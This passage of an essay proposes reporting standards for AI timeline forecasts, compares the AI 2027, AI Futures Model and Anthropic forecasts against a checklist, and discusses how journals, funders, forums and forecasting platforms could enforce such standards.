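Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 guidance for Open Philanthropy on "reasoning transparency" deals with a smaller problem. He complained that scientific papers rarely give the authors' confidence in each claim, and that some cite whole books without a page number. He mainly advises writers to start with a summary, point out which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and why. Kokotajlo's three inputs to the coding uplift model, each given with a reason, are a good example. The case for this advice is mostly common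 sense, since there is no equivalent of the Hub's scores to show that readers of such documents make better judgements.

However, it suits AI forecasting well because it doesn't require an outcome to score. Forecasters can state their confidence in a parameter today even if the event is 20 years away.

### Standards proposed for AI forecasts

In August 2026, Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, proposed a standard specifically for dated AI forecasts. Costa wants forecasters to report at least six things:

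1. exactly what they are predicting
2. which version of a benchmark they used, and how its scale relates to earlier versions
3. the AI system, tools and computing budget behind each score
4. how many systems have data on both the predictor and the outcome, and why others don't
5. how far their sources depend on one another
6. a fixed plan for testing the forecast against past data

The list comes from an audit of public data on 62 AI systems. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results. Forecasts that all rely on METR's data will tend to be wrong in the same direction, so averaging them would cancel out fewer errors than averaging pandemic forecasts did.

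Changes between benchmark versions can also look like progress, so readers need forecasters to report when they switch versions and to estimate the effect. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its old and new tasks. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a horizon that doubled every 5.5 months on the old scale would double about every 4.6 months on the new one. In April 2026 Kokotajlo switched to the new tasks and shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. A good part of that change may have come from the new scale rather than from faster progress. With only seven systems, though, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39, and the new scale may be the better one.

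Costa's list covers measurements thoroughly but leaves out judgement, even though guesses largely determined the date in the *AI 2027* forecast. It is also one person's proposal, whereas 46 people agreed on EPIFORGE.

Sarma and colleagues propose institutions rather than a checklist. They want independent teams to replicate influential models, compare their assumptions and look for ways they fail. They also call for tournaments, with standard wording, on events six to 24 months away. A footnote in their own report shows why forecasts should be labelled as medians or most likely years. It describes Kokotajlo as moving from about 2027 to about 2030, which compares his most likely year with his median, even though they thank him for feedback. They do disclose that AI systems drafted most of the text, though none of the other standards would have required them to.

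A third proposal is closer to the Forecast Hub. *We need Git for AI Timelines*, a 2026 forum post, suggests a shared repository in which each forecaster keeps a file with their distribution for an agreed event and gives a reason for every change. The post criticizes Kokotajlo for explaining a large revision by saying that a model impressed him, and compares this to a programmer labelling a change "fixed stuff because it now works". Someone from the AI Futures Project replied that the team could post smaller updates on its own site, but was wary of committing to something that might become a nuisance.

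### Three forecasts on one checklist

The table applies seven questions to three publications. The questions about the event, range, code and testing come mainly from EPIFORGE. Those about judgement and weaknesses also draw on Muehlhauser, and the one about varying assumptions comes from Saltelli and colleagues.

| Question | *AI 2027* timelines forecast, April 2025 | AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Anthropic's prediction, March 2025 |
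|---|---|---|---|
| Can people check whether the event has happened? | Mostly. The definition includes numbers for speed, copies and computing power. | Partly. No company is likely to face the choice that defines an Automated Coder. | Partly. The description is detailed, but there is no test for failure. |
| Does it give probabilities and a range? | Yes. | Yes. | No. It uses "expect" and "could". |
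| Can readers tell data from judgement? | Partly. It lists the ranges, but readers could think a fitted curve produced some of them. | Mostly. The team explains its guesses, but Kwa couldn't find the equations in one place. | No. Anthropic gave no inputs. |
| Can other people rerun it? | Mostly. The code was public, but not for a widely shared graph. | Yes, on a website, as long as the server keeps the old version. | No. There is no model. |
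| Did the forecasters test it on the past? | No. titotal did so later. | Partly. Its runs start in 2012, but past data also helped set the parameters. | No. |
| Did they vary the main assumptions? | Partly. They mixed several growth curves but fixed how fast doublings shrink. | Yes. Kokotajlo gave separate dates for different curves. | No. |
| Did they state the main weaknesses? | Partly. They gave overall views, but added a warning about intuition eight months later. | Yes. Lifland explained why his own date was later than the model's. | Partly. Amodei's essay allowed for a much longer wait. |

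The AI Futures Model meets these standards best, and most of its improvements are in areas where critics had attacked its predecessor. The most damaging omission from the original forecast was a backcast.

Readers can't use the checklist to judge which forecast is most likely to be right. Anthropic does worst on it, yet in Todd's comparison the leaders of AI companies predicted recent progress better than superforecasters did. EPIFORGE has the same limit because it is meant to improve reporting rather than forecasting. But nobody will be able to learn from Anthropic's documents whether the company had a good method or a lucky guess if powerful AI arrives in early 2027, or which assumption failed if it doesn't.

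It is reasonable to apply research standards to these few sentences, even though they come from a policy submission, because Anthropic sent them to the White House as a reason to act. The company could also have answered the second question by adding one percentage.

### Who could uphold the rules

Journals have the most obvious power to enforce a reporting standard, because they can refuse a paper that lacks a completed checklist. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found low adherence to the TRIPOD reporting guideline and urged journals and reviewers to enforce it. Journal enforcement would do little for AI timelines, which mostly appear on blogs and the forecasters' own websites. Work outside journals also tends to follow checklists less closely, as *Adherence of SARS‐CoV‐2 Seroepidemiologic Studies to the ROSES‐S Reporting Guideline* found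 for institutional and media reports on COVID-19 antibody surveys.

Funders have more influence, since nonprofits produce most of the forecasts. The US National Institutes of Health has required a data-sharing plan with grant applications since January 2023. A funder of AI forecasting could require public code and a change log. It should ask for a working link, because researchers can get around weaker rules. *Inter-rater reliability of the infectious disease modeling reproducibility checklist* describes how authors satisfy some journals by offering their data "on reasonable request".

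Forums such as LessWrong could add a short form to any post that contains a dated forecast, with fields for the event, the probability, and whether the date is a mode or a median. Forecasters could easily ignore the form, but readers would at least see the blank fields.

Forecasting platforms are probably the best place to start. The Hub didn't have to tell teams how to build their models, and they had good reason to submit because the CDC used the combined forecast in its public communications. A platform such as Metaculus could run the AI equivalent if a government office or a large newspaper agreed to use the results. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The host should also be independent of the forecasters, because it will have to decide whether an Automated Coder exists, which is much more open to dispute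 than a count of deaths.

### How much to ask of rough work

Reporting rules create extra work, often for volunteers. If Kwa had needed to complete all 19 EPIFORGE items and arrange a review of his small model, he might not have published it. The AI Futures Project's reluctance to take on more frequent updates suggests that extra work is a burden even for a full-time team.

Open Philanthropy thought that sharing almost all of one's reasoning was right for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that exists to make recommendations to the public, but not for itself, a funder making its own decisions. By the same principle, forecasters owe more explanation when they ask other people to rely on their forecasts.

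| Type of forecast | What the publisher should provide |
|---|---|
| Any forecast, including a rough post | The event, a probability, the date, whose view it is, and which inputs are guesses |
| A forecast that its authors promote to the public | All of the above, plus code or a reason for withholding it, a test on past data, results under rival assumptions, and a plain summary |
| A forecast that supports a demand on governments or companies | All of the above, plus an outside review, and the probability below which the authors would drop the demand |

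The standard in the first row would take Kwa or anyone else a few minutes to meet. The one in the last row could conflict with urgency, as in November 2026, but authors who can't wait for a review could publish the forecast first and add the demand later.

Audience size alone is a poor guide to how much checking a forecast needs. Few people read submissions to the White House, but one of them may be able to change national policy. Authors also can't always predict how far a rough post will spread. If a post becomes popular, its author could add the missing items within a few weeks, or put a note at the top saying that nobody has tested the model.
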